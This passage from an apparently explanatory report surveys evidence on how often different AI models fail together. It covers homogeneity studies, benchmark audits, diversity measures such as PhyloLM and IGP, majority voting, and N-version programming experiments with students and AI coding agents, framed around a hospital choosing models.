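Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a stricter comparison using responses from 43 of the original models. They looked at pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests of repetition within a model. Answering the same request therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the measured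 similarity.

Jiang and colleagues' most striking example was a request for a metaphor about time. They reported that responses from 25 models formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI model label what each response compared time to, the river appeared in 90% of responses from the 43 original models and weaving in only 3%. The rest were scattered over many less common ideas. The responses were thus even more concentrated on one idea than the original description implied.

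The most effective rewordings of the request, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images, cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of classifiable responses. They did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

Neither team has a good human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might also favour that metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses online but suspected that AI had written most of the ones they received.

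Models that repeat the same metaphor about a river haven't failed, because the metaphor isn't a wrong answer, but this kind of repetition matters for safety when someone asks several models for ideas to avoid overlooking something. If a hospital asks five models what might go wrong with a new drug-ordering system and all five list the same familiar problems, the fourth and fifth lists add little.

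### The mathematics questions that no model could answer

In June 2026, Josef Chen, whose proofs about the all-wrong rate (β) appear in the section on probability theory, reported measurements of β for 67 current models from 21 providers. All 67 models got the same 17 questions wrong out of 330 from MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, a rate of 5.2%. This looked like strong evidence that some shared errors would remain no matter how many providers were used.

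Chen's project page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), reports a September audit that traced all 17 cases to errors in the evaluation. Sixteen were grading errors. For example, some reference answers were written in forms such as "x=5" or "864 inches²", which the grading program could not match with any response. In the remaining case, a model's answer had been cut off. The corrected all-wrong rate is zero, and the results for other tests also changed.

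| Test | Missed by every model, as first reported | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard (harder mathematics) | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science), without answer options | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

The AIME mathematics test and the usual multiple-choice form of GPQA also had no questions that every model got wrong. Raters judged the one remaining MMLU-Pro question to be ambiguous. Some programming problems have several correct outputs, and once special checkers allowed for this, there were no problems left that every model failed.

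The science result had seemed especially important because Chen had concluded that models fail together more often when they write an answer than when they choose one from a list. But most of the ten questions in that group could not be answered without their options. At least one model correctly answered each of the 54 questions that could be answered without options, although all the models failed the same four under the strictest grading rule, which required all five AI judges to accept an answer.

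The audit also removes Chen's evidence that, among real mathematics models, pairwise correlations underestimate the all-wrong rate by a factor of about 2.5. His proof that they can underestimate this rate still holds, because it doesn't depend on these data.

Finding no question that all 67 models got wrong is only modestly reassuring for a hospital that uses three. Some questions may have been answered correctly by only one model, and the hospital may not have bought that one. The samples are also small. With no all-wrong questions among 330, the true rate could still be as high as 0.9% (at 95% confidence), and with none among 54, it could be as high as 5.4%. On MATH-500, the best single model gets 98.8% right, so even a perfect way of choosing among the models' answers would add only 1.2 percentage points.

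Faulty tests could affect the other surveys too. If an answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the true answer, and the grader will record this as a shared wrong answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* is a dataset and method for flagging suspect questions, including ones with wrong keys, in about a dozen tests. These include parts of MMLU, the exam questions that Kim and colleagues used from HELM.

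To estimate how much wrong answer keys could matter, suppose that 3% of the questions in a four-option test have the wrong answer marked as correct, and that two equally accurate models make independent errors, spread evenly over the wrong options.

| Each model's true accuracy | Apparent matching rate when both are marked wrong |
|---|---|
| 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 89% |

In this example, better models seem to share more of their mistakes even though their real mistakes are unrelated. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so the faulty questions account for a growing share of their apparent errors. The 3% is invented, and real models probably fail together more often on sound questions, which would weaken the effect. Faulty answer keys are also unlikely to explain why the Google and Writer models gave the same answer on almost all the questions they both got wrong, which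 made up 22% of the test. But they could partly explain why similarity rises with accuracy. A survey should therefore check the questions on which many strong models give the same "wrong" answer.

### What counts as independent?

Even with a perfect answer key, researchers have to decide how much agreement to expect from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that this choice can determine the result. Nikhil Garg was also on Kim and colleagues' team.

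Kim and colleagues' baseline treats all wrong options as equally likely, and Goel and colleagues' allows for each model's accuracy. Neither allows for some questions being harder than others. As Eckhardt and Lee showed for ordinary software, varying difficulty makes programs fail together even if separate teams wrote them. Jo and colleagues therefore added difficulty to the baseline using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. For a model with ability θ, the chance of a correct response is

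Φ(*a*θ + *d*)

Here *d* is how easy the question is, *a* is how strongly success on it depends on ability, and Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Any correlation left over after fitting this formula counts as excess agreement.

The excess fell sharply in the data from both leaderboards. On HELM, the correlation between some pairs of models went from strongly positive to slightly negative. By this standard, the models tend to fail together mostly because some questions are hard for all of them.

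Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty and found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. The two results are compatible because Goel and colleagues were checking whether difficulty explained why similarity rises with accuracy, not how much of the overall similarity it explains.

Jo and colleagues' baseline may also hide the kind of failure that matters most. They fitted it separately to every answer option, so it treats a wrong option that most models choose as one that is hard to avoid. If nearly all the models had learned from the same outdated dosing table, the old dose would look hard to avoid and little excess agreement would remain, even though patients would still get the wrong dose. Jo and colleagues prove that this problem has no complete statistical solution, because a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain any pattern of joint failure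 as independent.

Measured agreement also depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, they found little excess agreement. With no other models for comparison, the method attributed the errors these models shared to the difficulty of the questions. As they added models from other companies, the similarity among OpenAI's models became visible.

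Jo and colleagues repeated this analysis with 57 small programs that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many simple decision rules and tend to make similar predictions. The forests looked almost independent when analysed alone. Their similarity became visible only when the researchers added other kinds of program, including 25 artificial ones whose successes were random. Surveying only models from the same monoculture can therefore make them look independent.

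To find out which explanation fitted the leaderboards, Jo and colleagues allowed each model two kinds of ability instead of one. On Hugging Face, the models then formed two groups, which matched their developers more closely than their strengths by subject. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture. On HELM, both kinds of ability reflected overall accuracy. The data can't distinguish whether the models there are independent once difficulty is taken into account or are all too alike for the method to detect any shared weakness.

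### What a buyer can learn from a survey

The choice of baseline makes no difference to a hospital that wants to know how often its drafting and checking models will both be wrong, because it can count the joint failures directly. A wrong dose is just as dangerous to the patient when the prescription was hard for every model.

How the hospital should respond to those failures depends on their cause. If the models fail on the same prescriptions because the cases are inherently difficult, buying from another provider will help little, and a pharmacist should see those cases. If they fail because they learned from the same faulty material, a model trained on something else might catch the errors. The hospital can't determine the cause from the surveys, since they compare finished products that differ in many ways at once. Goel and colleagues note that establishing cause and effect would require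 a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

The hospital also can't get its own joint failure rate from these surveys. They use mostly multiple-choice exam questions, while real prescriptions involve incomplete records, unusual combinations of drugs and many more ways to be wrong. Two models that give the same wrong answer on 60% of the exam questions they both miss might match far less often when they have to write out a dose, or far more often if one outdated number is widely published.

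Surveys are more useful for ruling out bad combinations of models. The answers needed to compare two models are often already on a leaderboard, and Kim and colleagues recommend that leaderboards track correlations between models' errors as routinely as accuracy. A buyer could then have learned, before paying for both, that the Google and Writer models made nearly identical mistakes.

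## Tests of which diversity measure predicts shared failure

Leaderboards are of limited help with a new task that has no answer key yet. A hospital must then use other evidence to estimate how often two models will fail together. It can compare models in at least six ways.

| What the buyer compares | What the buyer needs | Needs questions with known answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider or model family | Public information | No |
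| Lineage distance | Published ancestry, or the models' continuations of short texts | No |
| Internal representations | Access to the inside of each network | No |
| Meaning of responses | Responses to the same prompts | No |
| Structure of responses | Responses to the same prompts | No |
| Errors | Answers to test questions | Yes |

Only the last comparison is direct. The other five are stand-ins, and they are useful only if they predict shared errors.

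A model's provider only weakly predicts shared failure. In Kim and colleagues' survey, provider and accuracy together explained 61% of the variation in how often pairs of models on HELM gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and accuracy accounted for most of that 61%.

Family labels may also be becoming less informative. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, gave 32 models from six families the same 10,000 prompts and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. For 21 of the models, the most similar model came from the same family. But several recent GPT, Gemini and Qwen models were most similar to a rival company's model, and the average difference between families was smaller for models released later. Part of this trend is probably due to improved accuracy, since the prompts came from standard benchmarks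 and models that get more questions right will give more similar answers.

Changing the model family also made little difference in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's fact-checking system, some models quote evidence about a claim, another model audits each quotation, and ordinary code works out the verdict. On 300 claims, the researchers changed only the auditor, replacing it with a model of similar size from another family. The system's verdicts were no more accurate, and no more independent of those of a single model that read the same evidence.

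Internal representations are the patterns of activity inside a network as it processes text. Outsiders can't compare them for most commercial models, because the companies keep the networks private. According to Qiao and colleagues, researchers also disagree about whether such comparisons show that networks trained on different data come to represent the world in the same way, and recent work finds that the apparent agreement weakens in larger samples. Even networks that represent a drug differently can make the same error, such as giving the same wrong dose.

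That leaves lineage, meaning and structure, and researchers can estimate all three from responses alone.

### A genetic distance between models

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method that geneticists use to compare populations. Geneticists sample animals from each population and measure how common each variant of a gene, or allele, is. PhyloLM treats each model as a population, each short piece of text as a gene, and the first four characters of the model's continuation as an allele. Models choose their words partly at random, so asking one model to continue the same text many times is like sampling many animals from one population.

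The distance is one that the geneticist Masatoshi Nei devised. If P₁ and P₂ are the shares of each allele in the two models' continuations, their similarity is

S = ΣP₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)

and their distance is −log S. Each sum runs over all the alleles of all the genes.

Suppose two models each continue the text "Take one tablet" 32 times, and every continuation begins with either "with" (as in "with food") or "once" (as in "once a day"). The first model writes "with" 24 times and "once" 8 times, and the second does the reverse. Their similarity is

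(0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75) / √((0.75² + 0.25²) × (0.25² + 0.75²)) = 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6

and their distance, using natural logarithms, is about 0.51. Two models with identical shares would have a similarity of 1 and a distance of 0. If we add a second text that both models always continue in the same way, each of the three sums grows by 1. The similarity rises to 1.375/1.625, or about 0.85, and the distance falls to 0.17.

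Both continuations in this example could be correct for the same patient. Two models can therefore have a large genetic distance between them and still make the same mistakes.

Yax and colleagues took their texts from solutions to mathematics problems and from code, and cut each off after 20 to 100 characters. They chose 128 texts and 32 continuations of each, or 4,096 short requests per model. This takes about a tenth as much text as running MMLU, a common exam-style benchmark.

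They applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and the distances mostly grouped the models into their known families. For five descendants of Mistral 7B with published ancestry, the distances computed from the mathematics texts reproduced the family tree exactly. The method also placed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models close together. Different organisations developed these models but trained them on versions of the same web archive, Common Crawl. The distance therefore seems to reflect shared training data as well as descent, which should make it more useful for predicting shared errors.

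Yax and colleagues also used the distances to predict test scores. They fitted a simple statistical model to all families but one and tested it on the family they had left out. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.68 with the true scores. However, a score shows only how many questions a model gets right, not which ones. Two models that both score 80% may miss the same questions or entirely different ones.

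The method works best when a model continues the text it receives. Most commercial models are available only through a chat interface, which adds hidden markers around the text, so the model replies to the text instead of continuing it. The first four characters of the reply may then be part of a polite opening. Yax and colleagues warn that this biases the distances, and analysed chat models separately.

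### Comparing how models build their responses

Tieman and Markou tested three diversity measures against the same record of shared wrong answers: PhyloLM, distance in meaning and their own IGP diversity. They first sent 100 open-ended prompts from the Artificial Hivemind study to 38 models from 20 providers, counting different settings of one model as separate models. Each model answered every prompt 50 times, for a total of 190,000 responses.

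Their measure relies on a file compressor, which shortens text by exploiting its patterns. Let C(x) and C(y) be the compressed lengths of responses *x* and *y*, and C(xy) the compressed length of the two joined. The compression distance is

(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

For example, suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes. If they have no patterns in common, the joined text compresses to 900 bytes and the distance is (900 − 400)/500 = 1. If shared patterns reduce the joined text to 700 bytes, the distance is 0.6.

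This distance also depends on the length of the responses and the characters they contain, which are weak evidence of how a model arrived at its answer. Tieman and Markou therefore randomly shuffled the bytes of every response 20 times. A shuffled response has the same length and characters but no words or sentences. For each prompt, they used the distances between shuffled responses to predict the distances between the real ones. A pair's IGP score is the actual distance minus the predicted one, averaged over the 100 prompts. A positive score means that the two models order and structure their text more differently than would be expected from length and characters alone.

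The correction can separate pairs of models that have nearly the same compression distance. The distance was 0.675 between a Granite and a Hermes model and 0.678 between GPT-5.6 and a Grok model, but the IGP score was −0.047 for the first pair and +0.013 for the second. In Tieman and Markou's examples, the Granite and Hermes models wrote closely matching one-line titles, while GPT-5.6 and the Grok model expressed the same meaning with different amounts of elaboration.

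The correction also reverses the main result. With accuracy held fixed, pairs with a larger uncorrected distance shared slightly more wrong answers (a correlation of +0.101), and the distance between shuffled responses had a stronger correlation in the same direction (+0.150). Only the corrected score was associated with fewer shared wrong answers (−0.148). Tieman and Markou suggest that length and characters mostly reflect habits of vocabulary and formatting unrelated to solving problems. That is plausible, but someone should repeat the test on a new set of models because the correction changes the sign of the result.

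### Scoring shared wrong answers

The models then answered questions from ten benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts). Each model answered each question five times, and Tieman and Markou compared every answer from one model with every answer from the other. Among the comparisons with at least one wrong answer, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer.

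For the hospital with the outdated dosing table, this raw rate is 50%. To correct for chance, Tieman and Markou divide the excess over the expected rate by the largest possible excess, and they call the result κ. Goel and colleagues' similarity measure uses the same formula.

The expected rate is the product of two rates. The first is how often two models that erred independently would both be wrong, among cases where at least one is wrong. For two models that are each wrong 5% of the time, this is 0.25/9.75, or about 2.6%. The second is how often the wrong answers of the remaining 36 models coincide. If they coincided half the time, the expected rate would be 1.3%, and κ for the hospital's two models would be about 0.49.

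This baseline allows for tempting wrong answers but not for hard questions, so κ still includes failures that come from shared difficulty.

Finally, Tieman and Markou ranked all 703 pairs of models by diversity and by κ and measured the correlation between the two rankings. They controlled for each pair's average accuracy and the gap between the two models' accuracies, since accuracy affects both how models write and which mistakes they share. They usually also controlled for distance in meaning when testing IGP diversity, and they tried controlling for IGP diversity when testing distance in meaning. A negative correlation means more diverse pairs share fewer wrong answers.

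### Which distances predicted shared errors

Tieman and Markou measured distance in meaning mainly with MiniLM, a program that reads only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a response. They repeated the analysis with two stronger programs, including Qwen3-Embedding, which reads almost every response in full.

| Measure of diversity | What they held fixed | Correlation with shared wrong answers | 95% interval |
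|---|---|---|---|
| IGP | Accuracy and meaning (MiniLM) | −0.216 | −0.309 to −0.122 |
| IGP | Accuracy and meaning (Qwen3) | −0.106 | −0.199 to −0.013 |
| Meaning (MiniLM) | Accuracy | −0.019 | −0.108 to +0.070 |
| Meaning (MiniLM) | Accuracy and IGP | +0.160 | +0.074 to +0.246 |
| Meaning (Qwen3) | Accuracy | −0.106 | −0.193 to −0.019 |
| Meaning (Qwen3) | Accuracy and IGP | +0.024 | −0.056 to +0.104 |
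| PhyloLM (30 models) | Accuracy | +0.017 | −0.040 to +0.073 |

With MiniLM as the measure of meaning, more IGP diversity went with fewer shared wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The link was strongest on Humanity's Last Exam (−0.452) and almost absent on GSM8K (−0.031). On average it was weak. Based on the squared correlation, IGP diversity explains about 5% of the remaining differences in rank with MiniLM and 1% with Qwen3. The link looks stronger when the extremes are compared without adjusting for accuracy or meaning. κ averaged 0.167 in the fifth of pairs with the least IGP diversity and 0.086 in the fifth with the most.

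Distance in meaning predicted shared failure less well in this analysis. With IGP diversity held fixed, models whose answers differed more in meaning did not share fewer wrong answers, whichever program measured meaning. With MiniLM, they shared more. Choosing models because they answer everyday questions differently may therefore not reduce shared failure.

Still, structure and meaning are closer in predictive value than the first row of the table suggests. The two measures rank pairs of models in much the same order (correlation about 0.8), so holding one fixed removes most of the variation in the other. With Qwen3, distance in meaning had some predictive value on its own, and the difference between the two measures, each tested with the other held fixed, was no longer statistically clear (−0.130, with an interval from −0.294 to +0.034).

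A further analysis gives better support for IGP diversity. A model may be far from every other model because of a general habit, such as terseness, whether or not its mistakes are unusual. Tieman and Markou therefore subtracted each model's typical level from the diversity measures and from κ. The adjusted values show whether two particular models differ more, and share fewer errors, than their general habits would predict. After this adjustment, the correlation for the IGP score was −0.257 with MiniLM and −0.248 with Qwen3, so using Qwen3, the better measure of meaning, hardly weakened it.

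The same adjustment also improved the rival measures. Distance in meaning, measured with Qwen3, had a correlation of −0.224 on its own and a small correlation of −0.105 (interval −0.185 to −0.025) when the adjusted IGP score was held fixed. So the finding that distance in meaning adds nothing to the IGP score holds in the main analysis but not after this adjustment.

PhyloLM's correlation changed from +0.017 to −0.086, with an interval from −0.157 to −0.016. Models at a greater genetic distance shared slightly fewer wrong answers than their general levels would predict. But this correlation shrank to −0.023 (interval from −0.060 to +0.015) when the adjusted IGP score was held fixed, while the IGP score kept a correlation of −0.270 when PhyloLM's distance was held fixed.

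The unadjusted IGP score is also sensitive to technical choices. When Tieman and Markou replaced their compressor, PPMd, with the more familiar gzip, the correlation shrank from −0.216 to −0.070, and its interval included zero. With gzip and Qwen3 together, it was slightly positive. Their tests on artificial sequences showed that PPMd picks up far more of the order in a text than gzip does, which would explain the difference. The correlation also depended on how they controlled for accuracy. Without controlling for meaning, it was −0.148 when they used accuracy rankings and −0.077, with an interval that included zero, when they used raw accuracies. When they used the version of the score that removes each model's typical level, the correlation was more stable and stayed clearly negative with all four compressors they tried.

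### Majority votes by five models

A buyer usually wants to know which set of models to choose, so Tieman and Markou also scored every possible set of five, 501,942 in all. To rank the sets by diversity, they used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct members a set has. It starts from a table of similarities between the members, in which 1 means identical. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of that table, divided by their total, the score is

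exp(−Σ*p* log *p*)

For five models, the score ranges from 1 if they are identical to 5 if they have no similarity. For two models with a similarity of 0.5, the values of *p* are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is about 1.75.

Tieman and Markou compared the 200 sets with the highest IGP diversity scores to other sets whose members were about equally accurate. A set answered a question if at least three of its five members agreed, and otherwise left it unanswered. The last row of the table shows the best single member of the diverse sets. Tieman and Markou chose that member using half of the questions and scored it on the other half.

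| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote by sets with high IGP diversity | 72.4 | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Vote by equally accurate sets | 71.6 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Best single member | 84.7 | 15.3 | 0 |

The diverse sets gave 1.26 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions (95% interval 0.35 to 2.17), a reduction of about a tenth, and did better on all ten benchmarks. Choosing sets by distance in meaning gave smaller reductions, of 0.26 to 0.48.

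About a third of the average reduction in wrong answers came from Humanity's Last Exam. On that benchmark, the diverse sets gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but they gave 1.2 fewer correct ones and left 5.5 more questions unanswered. The average reduction over the other nine benchmarks was about 0.9 wrong answers per 100 questions.

The best single member was right far more often than either vote. A hospital that wants as many correct answers as possible would therefore do better with its best model than with a vote of five. But the vote gave fewer wrong answers, because it left about one question in six unanswered. If a pharmacist handles those questions, the vote may be safer. A fair comparison would then also let the best single model decline to answer when it is unsure.

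The benefit of diversity also depended on the voting rule. When four of the five members had to agree, the diverse sets gave 5.0 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 5.7 for the other sets, but they also answered fewer questions. At the same number of answered questions, the two kinds of set were almost equally reliable. A strict rule already filters out most errors that only some members make, so diversity adds less.

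Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, found less benefit from variety. On difficult science benchmarks, they compared eight ways of choosing models for a group, including by size, accuracy and how much the models' answers differed. Adding more models often made the group worse than its best member. The groups that did best relative to a single model were chosen from within one family, which suggests that family labels are not a good guide to useful differences.

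### Measuring the errors themselves

A buyer with labelled questions can measure models' errors directly instead of relying on proxies, but some common error-based diversity measures are misleading. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Donghwan Kim, 2026) examined five of these measures on three benchmarks, with 20 to 30 models on each.

One measure, which he calls strict diversity, is the share of questions that two models do not both get right. If *a* is their average accuracy and *d* is the share of questions that both get wrong, strict diversity equals

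2(1 − *a*) − *d*

because adding the two error rates counts each joint failure twice. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions and are both wrong on 5%. Their strict diversity is 15%. Two much worse models, each right on 60% and wrong on exactly the same 40%, have a strict diversity of 40%. The second pair looks far more diverse, yet neither model could ever correct the other. Among real models, strict diversity was almost the same thing as low accuracy, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. A buyer who chose models by this measure would mostly be choosing weak ones.

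The joint failure rate *d* is more informative. For a vote of three, it determines the result together with the all-wrong rate (β). The vote is wrong whenever at least two members are wrong. If we add up the joint failures of the three pairs, we count a question once when exactly two members miss it and three times when all of them do. With *D* as the average joint failure rate of the pairs, the vote is therefore wrong at the rate

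3*D* − 2β

This explains why the votes under rules 1 and 2 in the section on probability theory had such different error rates. *D* was the same under both rules, and only β differed.

Since *D* appears in this formula, a link between low *D* and successful voting is partly arithmetic. Kim correlated *D* with the vote's gain over its best member, holding the best and the average accuracy fixed. The correlation was −0.398 on MMLU-Pro, −0.515 on TruthfulQA and −0.175 on MuSiQue, which tests reasoning across several documents. When he held all three members' accuracies fixed, the correlations shrank to −0.284, −0.204 and −0.065. The MuSiQue result was too uncertain to rule out a correlation of zero.

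A majority vote of three models beat the best of the three in only 10% of sets on MMLU-Pro, 5% on TruthfulQA and 0.6% on MuSiQue. In every set, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member missed. But two wrong members outvoted a correct best member about three to four times as often as two correct members outvoted a wrong one.

Kim also checked whether errors on one half of a benchmark predict how well a vote among the models will do on the other half. Adding measures of joint error to the best and average accuracy raised the explained variance by at most 6 percentage points, and adding them to the accuracy of every member raised it by almost nothing. So a buyer who wants the models' vote to be right should look at accuracy first. A hospital that sends the models' disagreements to a pharmacist should still count joint failures, since it can't work them out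 from accuracy alone.

### How close is the parallel with genetics?

In Tieman and Markou's main analysis, PhyloLM, which applies a distance from population genetics, did not predict shared wrong answers. IGP diversity, which is meant to capture how models produce their answers, did predict them. These results could be read as repeating the finding that neutral diversity is a poor guide to extinction risk across species, with lineage distance corresponding to neutral variation and IGP diversity to functional variation.

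The test of lineage is too weak to support the part of this reading that concerns lineage. Tieman and Markou could run PhyloLM only through chat interfaces, where its inventors expect it to be biased, and only on 30 models, because providers had withdrawn the other eight. They ran it again with their own 100 prompts in place of PhyloLM's 128 mathematics texts, and the two sets of distances between models agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.60. Descent doesn't change with the choice of prompts, so at least one set must measure it badly. A better test would use models with published ancestry, or open models that can continue raw text.

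PhyloLM's distance is also not neutral in the geneticists' sense, because the opening characters of a mathematics solution may be the first step of a right or wrong argument. Yax and colleagues successfully used the distance to predict test scores, which suggests that it carries some information about ability. Tieman and Markou found a small link after removing each model's typical level, which also counts against treating the distance as irrelevant. Their adjustment has a closer parallel in genetics, where many researchers prefer to compare populations of one species because differences between species can hide the effect of lost diversity.

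IGP diversity is also only a stand-in for functional diversity, or differences in what the models get wrong, because Tieman and Markou calculate it from replies to open-ended chat prompts without considering whether any answer is right. The results show that one stand-in predicts shared errors somewhat better than another.

The weak correlations may partly reflect which models were available. On a scale where 0 means identical meaning, every pair of the 38 models scored between 0.16 and 0.39. If most models write alike, even a good measure of their differences will vary little from pair to pair, which could weaken the correlations. A wider range of models might show a stronger or different link. Tieman and Markou's tests of votes can't show whether it would, because they used the same models and benchmarks as the tests of pairs.

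All ten benchmarks also require short answers that a program can mark. A model that manages a hospital's drug orders might instead work over many steps, searching records, using other software and passing messages to other models. Its mistakes could then become another model's input. Tieman and Markou leave such systems to future work and suggest applying their measure to records of models' actions.

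It isn't clear whether buyers should rely on past errors or on an indirect measure such as IGP diversity to predict failures that nobody has seen yet. Past errors measure shared failure directly, but only for the kinds of question in the test. Before race T of the corn blight spread, trials against older strains would probably not have revealed how much of the American crop shared a weakness. IGP diversity did predict errors on benchmarks that were not used to calculate it, but a record of errors on nine benchmarks might predict joint failures on the tenth even better. Comparing the two would show buyers whether labelled tests are worth paying for. Until someone does, a hospital should test its candidates on prescriptions with known answers and use IGP diversity only to choose between pairs that do about equally well.

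## Experiments that vary how models are made and combined

In an experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time, such as the model, the prompt or the training data, and see whether joint failures become rarer. Unlike leaderboards, such experiments can show which differences between models matter. The best-known one predates language models and used programs written by students.

### Students, AI agents and a missile interceptor

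*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee had just argued on theoretical grounds that they do not. Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students at two American universities. Each student worked alone to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, they ran all 27 on a million more inputs.

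Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on Shape of Code, calculates that two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent. In fact, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those. Using students from different universities did not prevent shared faults, since every fault that several programs shared appeared at both universities.

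Some of the shared mistakes were simple. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed on every input that made the second fail. Other shared mistakes did little harm to a vote. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail.

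Conversely, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated and sometimes lay in different parts of the programs. Joint failures therefore need to be counted directly, because looking for shared mistakes in the code would miss many of them.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the technique, and his former students had argued that a stricter development process would have prevented most of the faults. In their reply, Knight and Leveson pointed to a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. That experiment used a process close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part, but the programs still did not fail independently.

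Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents that write, run and correct code. They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and asked each model for one program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further inputs, 27 of those 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with an expected 115 if the programs had failed independently.

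The AI programs had 3.7 times the expected number of joint failures, and the students' programs had about 10 times. The AI programs' lower ratio is a misleading measure of their independence, because an input on which two programs fail counts the same as one on which 18 do. Ron and colleagues' figures imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. The 18 programs covered all three languages and came from several agent systems.

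The cause was a mistake in geometry. Parts of the specification require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is far larger than the smallest one, which has the outer two points at opposite ends of its diameter. The experiment can't show whether the programs shared this mistake because the geometry is hard or because the models had learned from the same faulty code.

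The effect of the mistake is clearer when three programs vote. The table gives average failures per million inputs, calculated from the counts in the two papers.

| | Students' programs | AI-written programs |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 387 |
| Majority vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| Majority vote of three, if failures were independent | 1 | 0.3 |

A single AI program failed less often than a single student's program, though Shape of Code notes that later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment. But voting made the students' programs 19 times more reliable and the AI programs only three times more reliable. A three-program vote fails on all 419 inputs whenever at least two of the programs belong to the group of 18, as they do in 31% of possible trios.

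Even the threefold improvement overstates how much voting helps. One AI program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures, and a vote nearly always overrules a single bad member. Without that program, single programs average 173 failures and votes of three average 123.

Ron and colleagues still consider voting worthwhile, because AI has made extra programs cheap and 68% of the trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests failed on any of the million inputs. Any three of these would therefore have done as well as the best mixtures, although nobody could have known this without running the million tests.

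### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

One specification can contain unusually difficult geometry, so a test on many problems is more informative. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models attempted each problem in five programming languages and with three kinds of prompt. One prompt asked only for a solution, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third asked for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination produced 900 programs per problem. Nogueira and colleagues then discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

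The researchers compared two faulty programs by counting the tests that both failed. If the programs fail *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub> of *T* tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is *F*<sub>1</sub>*F*<sub>2</sub>/*T*. For two programs that each fail four of ten tests, this is 1.6. The score *z* is the actual number minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation that chance would produce. If both programs fail the same four tests, *z* is (4 − 1.6)/0.8 = 3.

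The average *z* was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. But *z* equals ρ√(*T* − 1), where ρ is the error correlation and *T* is the number of tests, so it also rises with the number of tests. With ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases per problem, the scores correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.68 and 0.77. Programs therefore do fail together more on edge cases, but the difference is smaller than it appears from the scores.

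Pairs of programs from different models had a lower score than pairs from the same model, by 0.36 on ordinary tests and 0.78 on edge cases. Changing the language made a moderate difference. Changing the prompt lowered the score by only 0.03, so asking one model for an unconventional solution does little to make failures independent.

Nogueira and colleagues also had groups of three and five programs vote. They compared the improvement over a single program with the improvement voting would have given if the programs had failed independently. The table shows the first improvement as a share of the second.

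| | Three programs, all the same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, all the same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
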